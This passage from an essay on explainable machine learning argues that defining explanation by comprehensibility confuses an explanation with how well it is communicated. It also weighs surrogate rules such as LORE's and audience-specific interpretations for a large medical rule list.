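Defining explanation by comprehensibility seems to confuse an explanation with the conditions for communicating it well. Whether a nurse can follow the six-hour deduction affects whether it is worth presenting, but not whether the label follows from the rules or which features the label depended on. Räz might say that such a long deduction isn't an explanation, but this is partly a dispute about the word. Even on Räz's view, a false explanation isn't acceptable just because it is easy to grasp.

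The narrower usage makes more sense as a stipulation for researchers choosing between rule-based classifiers. Fidelity isn't in question for these classifiers, so researchers still need to find out only whether people can grasp the rules, which is what comprehensibility measures. They can reasonably call a short list "self-explanatory" if they mean that people can use it to answer most questions about how its labels depend on the recorded features.

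The stipulation is misleading for rules, such as LORE's, that only describe an opaque classifier. People may apply such a rule successfully, but that doesn't show that it matches how the classifier works.

Erasmus and colleagues also warn that if an explanation has to be understandable to doctors, patients and the public alike, simplicity may be the only available standard, and developers may build weaker systems as a result. They would rather keep a complex system and produce different interpretations for different people. For the 10,000-rule list, this could mean giving each nurse the few features that guarantee a patient's label. That might be enough to explain individual labels, but a dangerous rule about asthma could go unnoticed among the thousands of others for years if no patient's short explanation happened to reveal it.
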